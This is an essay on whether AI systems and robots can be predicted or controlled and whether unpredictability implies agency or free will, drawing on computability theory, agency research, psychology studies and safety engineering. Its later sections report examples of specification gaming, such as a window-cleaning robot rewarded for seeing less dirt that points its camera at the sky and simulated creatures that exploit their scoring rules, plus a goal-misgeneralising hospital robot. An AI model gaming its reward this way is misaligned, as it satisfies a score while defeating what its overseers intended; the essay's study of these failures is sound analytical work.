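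Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as which outputs it gives for which inputs. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, or trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do. For any property the theorem covers, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

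Suppose a company sells a tool that can always determine whether a control program will ever issue the command "drop". A customer who wants to know whether some unrelated program P stops on a certain input could write a new program that runs P on that input and then issues "drop". The new program will issue the command if P stops, and will never issue it otherwise. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

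The theorems are about all programs at once, so they do not prevent anyone from proving that one particular program never issues "drop". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code and control it completely. Engineers can also write programs in a restricted style that makes them easy to check. A checking tool can still be useful if it sometimes returns "don't know" or rejects some safe programs to be sure of catching the unsafe ones.

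The theorems also assume that programs may use unlimited time and memory. Anyone can find out whether a program will issue "drop" in its first thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle people could check every state it can be in. In practice, the calculation is usually too large, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

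Running a program does not reliably show what it will do, although Rahwan and Cebrian's wording suggests that it does. A program that has not stopped after a week may stop the next day or run forever. Engineers often learn more by proving something about a program than by watching it run.

### Can anyone predict a smarter machine?

Rice's theorem applies to programs regardless of how intelligent they are. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2019 for a limit that depends on intelligence. He claims that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions a system smarter than they are will take to achieve its goals, even if they know those goals.

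In his proof, he supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition no person is that smart, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This reasoning works in chess, because a player who always knew which move a grandmaster would make could make that move and play equally well. It is much weaker outside such games, where someone who can predict an agent's decisions may not be as intelligent as the agent.

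People can use tools to predict what a program will do. Anyone with a copy of a chess program and a fast enough computer can find out what the program will play, and nobody would say that this makes them as smart as the program. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the computer together are as smart as the program, but then his conclusion would cover only people without computers, and the engineers who need to predict a robot have computers.

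People can also predict a machine's decision when they have information that it lacks. Suppose a robot's owner moves the mugs to a different cupboard while the robot is charging. If she then asks it for a mug, she can predict that it will go to the old cupboard, even if it is far more intelligent than she is.

Finally, the proof is unclear about how many decisions the person must predict. Matching a superintelligence would require predicting nearly all of its decisions, including the hardest ones. Even if nobody can do that, people may still be able to predict the decisions they care about most, such as whether a robot will enter a room it was told not to enter. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical predictions can be better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That conclusion does not follow, because a programmer doesn't need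 to predict any of a chess program's moves to prove that it never makes an illegal one.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay that calls the earlier arguments brief and rather informal, tries to repair the proof. It starts from the idea that a more intelligent agent has a more accurate model of its environment. To predict the agent, an observer has to capture what is in that model, but a less intelligent observer has only a less accurate model to do it with. One objection is that the observer's model might be simpler or faster. The essay replies that more intelligent agents will generally also have faced more pressure to be efficient, and that artificial networks are already much faster than people.

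This version has the advantage that prediction gets harder gradually as machines improve, instead of becoming impossible at some threshold. But it compares the whole of each model, whereas the owner with the mugs needs a better model of only one cupboard.

Despite these objections, a more modest claim holds: people without tools usually can't predict the detailed choices of a system that is better than they are at the task. But a mediocre system may also surprise people by trying options they would never consider.

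### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Yampolskiy also quotes a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about AI risk, on what people can still predict. A weak chess player facing former world champion Garry Kasparov cannot predict his moves but can be almost certain of losing.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment suggests that this confidence need not come from knowledge of the moves. In it, the weak player estimates, for each position, how likely Kasparov is to make each possible move, and a computer then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. She is exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's, yet she should expect to beat the computer. If Kasparov makes a move that she gave a 1% chance, she has probably overlooked something, whereas the same move from the computer is probably a blunder.

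*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with Stockfish 17, a chess program that no human can beat. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but no player can trace them all. A surprising move by a stronger player is therefore evidence that the weaker player has missed a consequence.

Predicting the result in this way requires knowing the system's goal and that the system can reach it. The system doesn't have to be intelligent. The owner of a thermostat can't predict exactly when the heating will come on next week, because that depends on the weather and on who leaves a window open, but she can predict that the room will stay near 20 degrees.

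Robots differ greatly in how predictable they are. Google DeepMind's model sorted brackets reliably enough for a manager to expect almost any given bracket to reach the right container, without knowing any of the finger movements in advance. When it folded trousers, even the result was hard to predict. People who are mistaken about a robot's aim will also be confident about the wrong thing. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have predicted that it would make a great many bottles, but a factory better at making them would have been more likely to bankrupt him.

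### When past behaviour supports two predictions

An observer may know a competent system's aim and still need to predict what it will do when its circumstances change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how far someone who has watched an AI system in one environment can predict its decisions in another.

The three Google DeepMind researchers made assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the system acts as though it had an internal model of how its decisions affect the world, and that it always takes the decision with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning its model is correct about the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer has as much data from that environment as she likes, including the results the system is trying to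 maximise, and the only thing she can't see is the model.

Bellot and colleagues then define two degrees of predictability in a new situation. A system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because that decision would not be the best under any internal model that fits what she has seen. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

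Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients are of five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. The table lists which treatments lead to recovery, first in the original environment and then, according to two possible internal models, when something holds blood pressure at level 1.

| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Recovers originally with | Model 1: recovers at level 1 with | Model 2: recovers at level 1 with |
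|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B only | A only |

In the original environment, two of the five types recover with A and three with B. Both models therefore give expected recovery rates of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. They also fit everything the observer can record about blood pressure and recovery, so she cannot tell which one the system has.

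A hospital considers using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Under Model 1, one type in five recovers with A and four in five recover with B, so the expected recovery rates are 0.2 and 0.8, and the system chooses B. Under Model 2, four types in five recover with A and two in five with B, so the rates are 0.8 and 0.4, and the system chooses A.

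The models match on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 all along. They differ on types 2, 3 and 5, which nobody has observed at that level. Watching another million patients in the original environment would not help, because patients of these three types would still have blood pressure at level 0.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a change like this, which fixes a variable at a known value. She works out each decision's lowest and highest expected results across all models that fit the data. She can rule out a decision if and only if its highest expected result is below the lowest expected result of some alternative.

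In the example, patients of types 1 and 4 make up 0.4 of the total and are certain to recover with B. Any number of the other 0.6 might recover, so the recovery rate for B could be anything from 0.4 to 1. With A, only type 4 is certain to recover and type 1 is certain not to, so the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment. If level 1 had been more common originally, both ranges would have been narrower, and she might have been able to rule one out.

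According to other results in the paper, the ranges narrow when the observer sees the system perform competently in several environments, and widen when the system's model of the original environment is only approximately right. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule anything out, however much data she has.

These limits apply to someone who knows only the system's past behaviour. Developers may also be able to examine the network's internal workings, or test the system on simulated patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it picks. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for testing a machine in the conditions where people will use it, because a long and spotless record elsewhere may not be enough. The system in the example never malfunctions or acts at random, and it always pursues the same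 goal.

### Which limits apply to a household or factory robot?

The halting problem and Rice's theorem hardly affect ordinary robots. A typical robot model performs a limited number of operations for each stretch of movement, and engineers can add a timer that stops the motors if a command arrives late. The theorems are more relevant to a robot that runs code a language model has just written, because nobody has restricted that code to an easily checked form, though a timer works there too.

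A household robot can be hard to predict without being smarter than its owner, so Yampolskiy's argument is not the main problem either. The owner can't work out how the robot will pick up a sock because she would need to do billions of multiplications, even if the robot were rather stupid. In most cases she doesn't need to know, as long as the sock ends up in the basket and the robot doesn't step on the cat.

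Batching matters only for some designs. A robot that sends its camera images to a shared server may move differently when the server is busy, but if the robot runs its model on its own computer, no one else uses the model and engineers can keep the batch size constant. Removing this variation helps mainly after something has gone wrong, when investigators with the recorded images and the original settings can replay the decision. It helps much less with predicting what the robot will do, because no one has the future camera images in advance, and no two images of a real kitchen are identical.

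Chaos limits how precisely people can predict what happens when a robot drops a glass or a towel crumples in its hands, but they can often plan around this limit. They may not know where the pieces of glass will land, but they can keep children out of the kitchen or give the robot plastic cups.

The limit that Bellot and colleagues describe is the most serious one for a robot at home. Suppose a robot tested in a warehouse slowed down for every person it met, and all of them wore reflective vests. Its record fits a policy of slowing down for people and a policy of slowing down for vests equally well. Under the second policy, it would not slow down for someone in a dressing gown. Developers can test for this if they think of it, but homes contain far more combinations of people, pets, furniture and lighting than anyone will think of.

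A factory can avoid much of the problem without changing the robot. Its managers can keep the lighting constant, order identical brackets and fence out visitors, so that the robot works in nearly the same conditions in which engineers tested it. The same model of robot could therefore be quite predictable on a production line and much less so in a home kitchen, even if it is deterministic in both.

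## Does unpredictability make a machine an agent?

Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but the die isn't trying to do anything. If the players change the rules so that a six loses, it will still come up six about one time in six. By contrast, when an honest woman finds a wallet, her friends can be almost sure that she will return it, because they know what she cares about. They could also predict that she would keep it from the man asking for it if she learned that he was a thief.

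The die is therefore unpredictable but not an agent, while the woman is an agent whom other people can largely predict. Robots come in all four combinations of predictability and agency. The observer in the table knows what the robot is for but has not read its code.

| | Largely predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Not an agent** | A welding arm that repeats a fixed sequence | A toy robot that makes every turn at random |
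| **Agent** | A delivery robot that plans its way to a hospital ward and changes the plan if a lift stops working | A table-tennis robot that adapts to its opponent and varies its serves |

The table-tennis robot is hard to predict partly because it plays to win. An opponent who could tell where each serve would land would return more of them. Opponents can still predict that the robot will try to win the point, whereas the toy robot has no aim that would help anyone predict its next turn. A single surprising movement isn't enough to tell whether a robot belongs in the top row or the bottom one, and researchers disagree about what would be.

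### Three accounts of agency and one robot vacuum

A robot vacuum might follow hand-written rules that make it start at nine every morning, map the flat as it drives, clean each room in strips, turn when it bumps into something, and return to its charger when the battery runs low.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated agency as a matter of explanation. People take what he called the intentional stance towards something when they predict its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts on them sensibly. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

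This stance works quite well for the vacuum's owner. If she assumes that it wants a clean floor and believes its map, she can predict that it will skip the bedroom when the door is shut and drive to the wrong corner if she moves the charger. For Dennett, that makes it a very modest kind of agent, like a thermostat. But she could have made the same predictions from the manual. List would call either machine a choice-making agent only if that description explained its behaviour better than one without goals. He thinks the thermostat fails this condition, and the vacuum seems to fail it too.

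Dennett treats agency as a kind of predictability. If the vacuum's movements fitted no goal, the intentional stance would not help its owner predict them, and she would have less reason to call the vacuum an agent. So even this permissive account doesn't support the idea that unpredictability makes a machine an agent.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed three conditions for agency that don't mention beliefs or desires. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. The vacuum is interactive because it turns when it hits a chair leg, and autonomous because it sets off at nine without anyone touching it. Engineers often use "autonomous" in a slightly different sense. In *Making Moral Machines*,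 Formosa and Ryan explain that a machine is autonomous in this sense if it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without a person controlling it in real time. This excludes a robot programmed to drive a single route. The vacuum meets this definition too.

Adaptability is harder to judge. After a week, the owner notices that the vacuum no longer bumps into the sofa and concludes that its rules have changed. The engineer who wrote the code disagrees, because the rule was always to steer around anything on the map, and only the map has changed. Floridi and Sanders can accept both answers because they hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. The vacuum is an agent at the owner's level but not at the engineer's.

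Judging agency at a chosen level of description is convenient for people who deal with a machine only from the outside, but it can't settle an argument between people who choose different levels. Samuel, who wrote his checkers program, could describe it at a level where the learning rule never changed, while someone who regularly lost to it would naturally choose a different level.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead suggests testing whether a system would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. The paper defines systems that would do so as agents. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does qualify, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become poorer.

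Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse that heads right may be after the cheese, but a clockwork mouse that always goes right does just as well.

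To tell a real mouse from a clockwork one, an experimenter can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or leave the cheese where it is and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. After either change, heading left gives the 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. A real mouse that has had time to learn about the change will switch to heading left, but the clockwork mouse won't. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like these reveal which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

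The equivalent experiment on the vacuum is to reverse its motor so that it blows dust out. At nine the next morning it will still go through every room, strip by strip, spreading dust, so it fails the test as far as clean floors are concerned. But its designers would have written different rules if they had known about the motor. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of a thermostat, which is not an agent by itself but is one when considered together with the process that created it. They also say that a learned policy is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, but that the training process that produced it is. A better version of Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's is therefore that, in a simple machine, what looks like the pursuit of a goal often comes from the people or the training that shaped it.

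The vacuum's routes are a less clear case. If a wall goes up and the vacuum adds it to the map, it will take another way to the charger. That looks like a new policy if the map is part of the policy. Otherwise, it looks like the old policy with a new input. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

The same ambiguity affects robots controlled by a language model. Suppose an engineer swaps two wires, so that the command to turn left turns the robot right. If the model detects this, records it and gives the opposite command from then on, the robot has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, even though the model's weights are frozen. The robot therefore passes the test only when it is considered together with its notes, rather than as a fixed formula.

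Unpredictability is not a sign of agency on any of these accounts. The toy robot that turns at random can change state without a stimulus, so it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it never changes its rules. Its owner also can't use the intentional stance to predict what it will do, and it would keep turning at random even if every left turn made it fall down the stairs.

### Why randomness doesn't give a robot free will

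Many people would grant that a robot pursues goals but deny that it has free will, because its program determines what it does. Some randomness may therefore seem necessary for a robot to have free will.

Suppose a hospital robot uses a random number to decide whether to wait for patients crossing the corridor, and waits nine times out of ten. One afternoon it doesn't wait and knocks over an old man. If someone could replay that afternoon many times, the robot would wait in about nine replays out of ten. Its goals, information and rules would be the same each time, so nothing about the robot explains why it didn't wait this time. The random number made more than one outcome possible, but it gave the robot no more control over what it did.

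Language models usually select their words partly at random. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this randomness introduces "indeterminacy, not authorship", and that an action is free because the agent can regard it as its own, not because nobody could foresee it. The point is correct, but it doesn't show that a system which uses randomness can't choose. A robot that reaches around a bottle on the left or the right at random may still reliably get the cup. Engineers can also turn off a language model's random sampling, but doing so doesn't settle whether the model chooses anything.

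Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. In a survey of philosophers that List cites, almost 60% took this view. The view's appeal comes from distinctions people already draw. A court, for example, treats a planned murder differently from harm caused while sleepwalking. It considers whether the act came from the person's beliefs and aims in the normal way, not whether he broke the laws of nature or chose his own character.

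List gives three conditions for free will. The system must act towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to its action.

The last condition is the most useful for robots. Suppose a delivery robot drives down a corridor with the goal of reaching ward 3. The goal makes the difference, in List's sense, if the robot would not have taken the corridor without that goal, and with it would still have done so in slightly different circumstances. The particular pattern of electrical signals in its chips does not make the difference, because the robot would have taken the same corridor with many other patterns. The random number in the hospital robot did make the difference between waiting and not waiting, but it was neither a belief nor a goal.

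According to List, a deterministic machine can meet the condition about alternatives because what is possible depends on the level of description. The robot's exact physical state, together with its inputs, leaves only one next step. A description of its goals and information, such as that it has two urgent deliveries to make, leaves out most of the physical detail. Many exact states fit that description, and some lead the robot to ward 3 first and others to ward 5. Both are therefore possible given that description, and List argues that choices exist at this level.

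By that standard a die also has alternatives, because the description "someone rolls the die" leaves six results open. List can reply that the die has no goals and so fails his other conditions. People who think determinism rules out freedom have a more serious objection. If the robot's exact state already settles that it will go to ward 3, leaving that state out of the description does not give the robot the ability to go to ward 5. The disagreement is about whether anything can have the ability to do otherwise when its exact physical state settles what it will do. If nothing can, people whose brains work deterministically lack that ability too.

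Compatibilists also disagree about whether a free act requires alternatives. Martin Luther, refusing to take back his criticism of the Church, supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett regarded this as a free act by a man who could not have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have acted otherwise, but only by abandoning his values. On either reading, Luther's friends could have predicted his answer. Similarly, List says his own friends can always predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but the order is still his choice.

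### Do any AI systems meet these conditions?

The Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela thinks some machines are agents. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his study of two agents that run on large language models, a program called Voyager that plays the computer game Minecraft and an imaginary drone called Spitenik. Martela concluded that generative AI has goals, makes genuine choices and controls its actions.

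An imaginary drone can illustrate a definition but isn't evidence about real drones. Voyager is a better example. Someone who wants to know why it is digging will learn more from being told that it needs iron for a pickaxe than from a list of billions of weights. If List's conditions are the right ones, Martela has a reasonable case for a limited kind of free will, which he calls functional.

List's account of free will risks making unpredictability a test of agency again. He refuses to attribute free will to a simple chess computer, because people can explain its moves as a fixed rule that turns one position into the next. He would attribute it to an AI system too complex for such an explanation to be practical. This seems to imply that a machine could lose its free will because researchers had learned how it works. List can avoid this implication because he treats a good explanation in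 terms of goals as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, so learning how a machine works wouldn't itself remove its agency. Even so, people's inability to read a network's weights should count for little as evidence. The evidence has to come from how well the machine's supposed goals explain what it does, especially in situations where a system without those goals would behave differently.

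Keshet accepts much of the compatibilist picture but concludes that language models have no free will. He argues that a system with free will must have states that are about something for the system itself. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken, because her thought means something to her. A thermometer that reads 22°C when the room is colder is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet also requires that the system can take an action as its own, so that it can stand by the action or disown it. He thinks language models meet neither requirement, because they produce text from statistical patterns and have no unified point of view from which to endorse it.

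He supports this partly with an incomplete description of how the models work. He writes that training teaches a model to predict the next piece of a human text and doesn't use random sampling. This is true of the first stage of training. Developers now commonly add a stage of trial and error, in which the model generates its own attempts and a procedure rewards the successful ones. That doesn't prove that the model has reasons, but it means that the effects of its outputs helped shape it.

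Keshet also argues that a model trained only on text knows words solely through other words. He extends this argument to models that process images or sound, saying that they often neglect these inputs and rely on their statistical knowledge of language. The extension is less convincing for a robot, because a robot that ignored its camera would usually miss when it tried to pick up a cup.

The most general problem is that describing a system's mechanism can make any system look mindless. Dennett, in a passage that List quotes, describes people as "made of mindless robots and nothing else", meaning their cells. If a person can mean something while each of her neurons only responds to chemicals, then a description of a model's arithmetic can't by itself show that the model means nothing. Keshet leaves room for physical systems that do have meaning, so he needs to explain which physical feature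 the models lack. His best evidence is behavioural. A model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in the next, without being able to reconcile the two. Researchers can test for that ability, and a model that noticed and resolved such conflicts would weaken his case.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that robots might not be autonomous even if engineers gave them every capacity that people have, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to question their own values. They rely on Alfred Mele's example of Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because of values she came to hold in the ordinary way. Ann has a psychological twin with the same values, but someone else implanted them. Mele regards Ann as autonomous and the twin as not, although nothing inside them differs. On this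 reasoning, a robot is like the twin because engineers produced its values.

The example is persuasive, but it depends on the values being implanted. People usually object to manipulation because it overrides values the victim already had. A new robot has no earlier values to override, so it is more like a child whose parents choose how to raise her. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that engineers control a robot's values far more precisely than parents control a child's. That is plausible for hand-written rules but much less so for large trained networks, because developers often discover a network's preferences by testing it.

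*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, distinguishes free will from what it calls functional autonomy. It cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed that the robots were conscious. List considers consciousness a separate matter and points out that a being could in principle make choices without feeling anything. This is partly a dispute about a word. If most people mean something conscious by "free will", a headline announcing that AI has it will mislead them, even when the study itself defines the term carefully.

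### Samuel's dilemma

Samuel argued that anyone who thinks a machine has a will must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion. Compatibilists reject his assumption that a mechanism can't produce a real will.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that free will is real, without appealing to anything supernatural, because explanations of human behaviour need it. Economists explain what people buy, and historians explain why generals retreated, by assuming that these people had options and chose among them for reasons. Nobody has an equally good explanation that mentions only cells and molecules. List concludes that free will exists at a higher level than the physical processes that produce it, and that it is consistent with deterministic laws of physics. A traffic jam is similar in one respect, since it is real even though it consists only of cars.

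Some philosophers and scientists accept what Samuel thought absurd, that human free will is an illusion. If they are right, Samuel can't use a lack of free will to distinguish robots from people.

Samuel's argument therefore doesn't prove that no machine could have a will, though he may still be right that his own checkers program had none. The program chose moves using a short scoring formula, and List would probably group it with the simple chess computer. Anyone who claims that a modern robot has no will needs evidence about that robot, beyond the fact that it is a machine and follows a program.

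### Why people see a will behind surprises

Unpredictability isn't a sign of a mind, though people often treat it as one. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz and colleagues (2010) argued that people do this partly to feel that they understand and control their surroundings. In several experiments, people attributed more humanlike minds to gadgets when the researchers made the gadgets seem less predictable. In the last experiment, treating something as humanlike also made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

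The habit of treating unpredictable machines as agents is understandable. When the rules of chess alone don't explain an opponent's move, it helps to ask what the opponent is trying to achieve. The same question is useless for a gadget that behaves at random, but asking it may still make the owner feel that she understands the gadget. An owner who decides that her printer hates her can explain every paper jam but is no better at predicting the next one.

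The kind of surprise also affects how people see a machine. In *No Fair!!*, Short and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. It either played fairly, announced that it had won rounds it had lost, or changed its hand after seeing the other player's. People engaged more with the robot when it cheated and attributed more mental states to it. They tended to treat the false announcements as a malfunction and the changed hand as deliberate cheating.

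The players' reaction made some sense. A robot with a faulty camera might easily announce the wrong winner, but few faults would make it change a losing hand to the winning one. The players were responding to a movement that served a goal, which is better evidence of agency than surprise alone. Yet the researchers had programmed the robot to cheat, so the purpose some players saw behind the changed hand was real but belonged to the researchers, as Samuel would have expected.

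A 2026 brain study separated people's surprise at a robot from the robot's appearance. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had people talk and make decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the experiment. The participants were 50 healthy men, and each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, and the other half met one that said the same things without moving. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

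Each man had three conversations with the robot. In each one he chose the most useful object for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings, and the robot tried to change his mind. The robot behaved sensibly in the first two conversations, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, interrupted him and defended its suggestions with bad logic. The researchers measured activity at the front of his brain, tested his saliva for the hormone oxytocin, asked how much he trusted the robot, and counted how often he took its advice.

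Trust fell sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. But brain activity differed: it rose in regions people use to reason about other minds when the expressive robot made mistakes, but not when the motionless robot made the same ones. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) concluded that the men treated the expressive robot's errors more like a person breaking a social rule and the motionless robot's more like a glitch. Oxytocin, which many people link with affection, also rose when the robot erred. Because higher levels were associated with lower trust during the expressive robot's errors, the researchers interpret the hormone as a sign of suspicion in this setting.

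The study measured trust and brain activity, but neither directly measures whether the participants thought the robot had a will. Those brain regions are also active in other kinds of thinking, and all the participants were men. The mistakes also came last in the main sequence, when participants might have been tired or bored, though Topoglu and colleagues found small effects in the same direction when they varied the order.

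Both robots made the same mistakes from the same script, so if surprise alone made people respond to a robot as a social partner, the two groups should have responded alike. The nodding and eye contact changed how people responded, although they were no evidence of what had caused the mistakes. When a witness reports that a robot did something on purpose, the robot's eye contact may be part of the reason.

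## When is an unexpected action a glitch?

When a robot does something unexpected, people usually suspect a glitch. In the narrow sense, a glitch, or malfunction, occurs when a fault in the hardware or software makes it depart from what engineers specified. Samuel allowed malfunctions as the only exception to his rule that a machine outputs only what people have put into it. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a malfunction and how many unexpected actions malfunctions cause.

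### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people treat as the same thing when they talk about glitches. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined the three terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

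Suppose a dishwashing robot has a worn sensor in its elbow, which is a fault. The sensor gives the wrong angle, so the robot's computer stores the wrong position for the hand, which is an error. The hand then hits a glass, which is a failure. If the sensor is worn at only one end of its range, the fault stays dormant until the elbow moves to that end. An error may not cause a failure, for instance if nothing is in the hand's way.

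The meaning of "correct service" is less clear. Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its intended function, not by the written specification of that function. A system that meets its specification can therefore still fail if the specification was wrong. They accept that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines failure more narrowly in *Engineering a Safer World*. Under her definition, a component that satisfies its specified requirements has not failed, even if those requirements led to something undesirable.

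Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupted its owner by making too many bottles, failed under the broad definition because the owner's order did not describe what he wanted the factory for. It did not fail under the narrow definition, because none of its components did. The broad definition suits customers, who don't care whether a machine that ruined them met its specification. But it makes Samuel's claim that only malfunctions produce unwelcome results true by definition, whatever machines do. Under the narrow definition the claim is informative, but safety engineers have good evidence that it is false.

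### Accidents in which nothing broke

Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals. This noise was normal, and engineers expected it. But the programmers had been led to believe that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other.

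Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented it, because both already worked as specified. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make a similar point about the work of Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies. Perrow concentrated on failures that combine in unexpected ways, but working parts can combine badly too.

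The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for the two kinds of problem in road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These include random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out, and systematic failures, such as those caused by a programming mistake. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies, in which the specification leaves something out or the system can't perform well enough in some situation.

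The distinction applies to self-driving cars, since they are robots. ISO 26262 covers a camera cable coming loose, while ISO 21448 covers cases where the camera works but the software doesn't recognise a man carrying a large mirror across the road.

ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to the newer standard that the older one assumes the intended function is safe. A car that relies on sensors may still behave dangerously without any of the faults the older standard covers. It may misperceive its surroundings, cope badly with unusual conditions, or make decisions that people don't expect. ISO notes that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning. A driver who thinks an assistance system is on when it is off can also cause a hazard, even though nothing has broken.

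ISO concedes that one could interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, so a defender of the tool view might reasonably reply that a car which can't recognise a man with a mirror simply has a faulty design. But engineers have to look for the two problems in different ways. They can find the loose cable by comparing the car with its drawings, but no drawing shows what is wrong with the software, so they have to look for situations that nobody has listed. ISO 21448 has a chapter on evaluating such unknown scenarios. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

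### Five causes of an unexpected action

An unexpected action can come from at least five kinds of cause.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A worn joint sensor makes a warehouse arm put every box down two centimetres too far left. |
| Coding error | A programmer enters a stopping distance in inches where the program expects centimetres, so a delivery robot stops too close to doors. |
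| Misspecification | Developers reward a window-cleaning robot for seeing less dirt, and it learns to point its camera at the sky. |
| Distribution shift | A fruit-picking robot trained in sunlight misses the strawberries under greenhouse lamps. |
| Competent pursuit of an unintended goal | In training, a hospital robot always found the pharmacy at the end of the corridor. After the pharmacy moves, it still drives skilfully to the end of the corridor. |

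Only the worn sensor and the wrong unit are malfunctions in the narrow sense. The causes can overlap. For example, a typing mistake in a reward is both a coding error and a misspecification. The hospital robot and the fruit picker both went wrong because conditions changed, but only the fruit picker lost its skill. The hospital robot used its skill to reach the wrong place.

### Robots that met the score and missed the point

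Many of the best examples of misspecification come from digital evolution, in which a computer generates many random robot designs or control programs, scores each one in a simulator, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The researchers write the scoring rule but not the designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such experiments going wrong, or at least differently than the researchers expected.

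In work published in 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could travel over land. He scored them on their average speed during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop limbs or crawl like snakes. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, since a tall body moves quickly as it falls. Some turned somersaults to keep going. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

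Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was already high. So he changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better. These were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked their foot, which was the lowest block, off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

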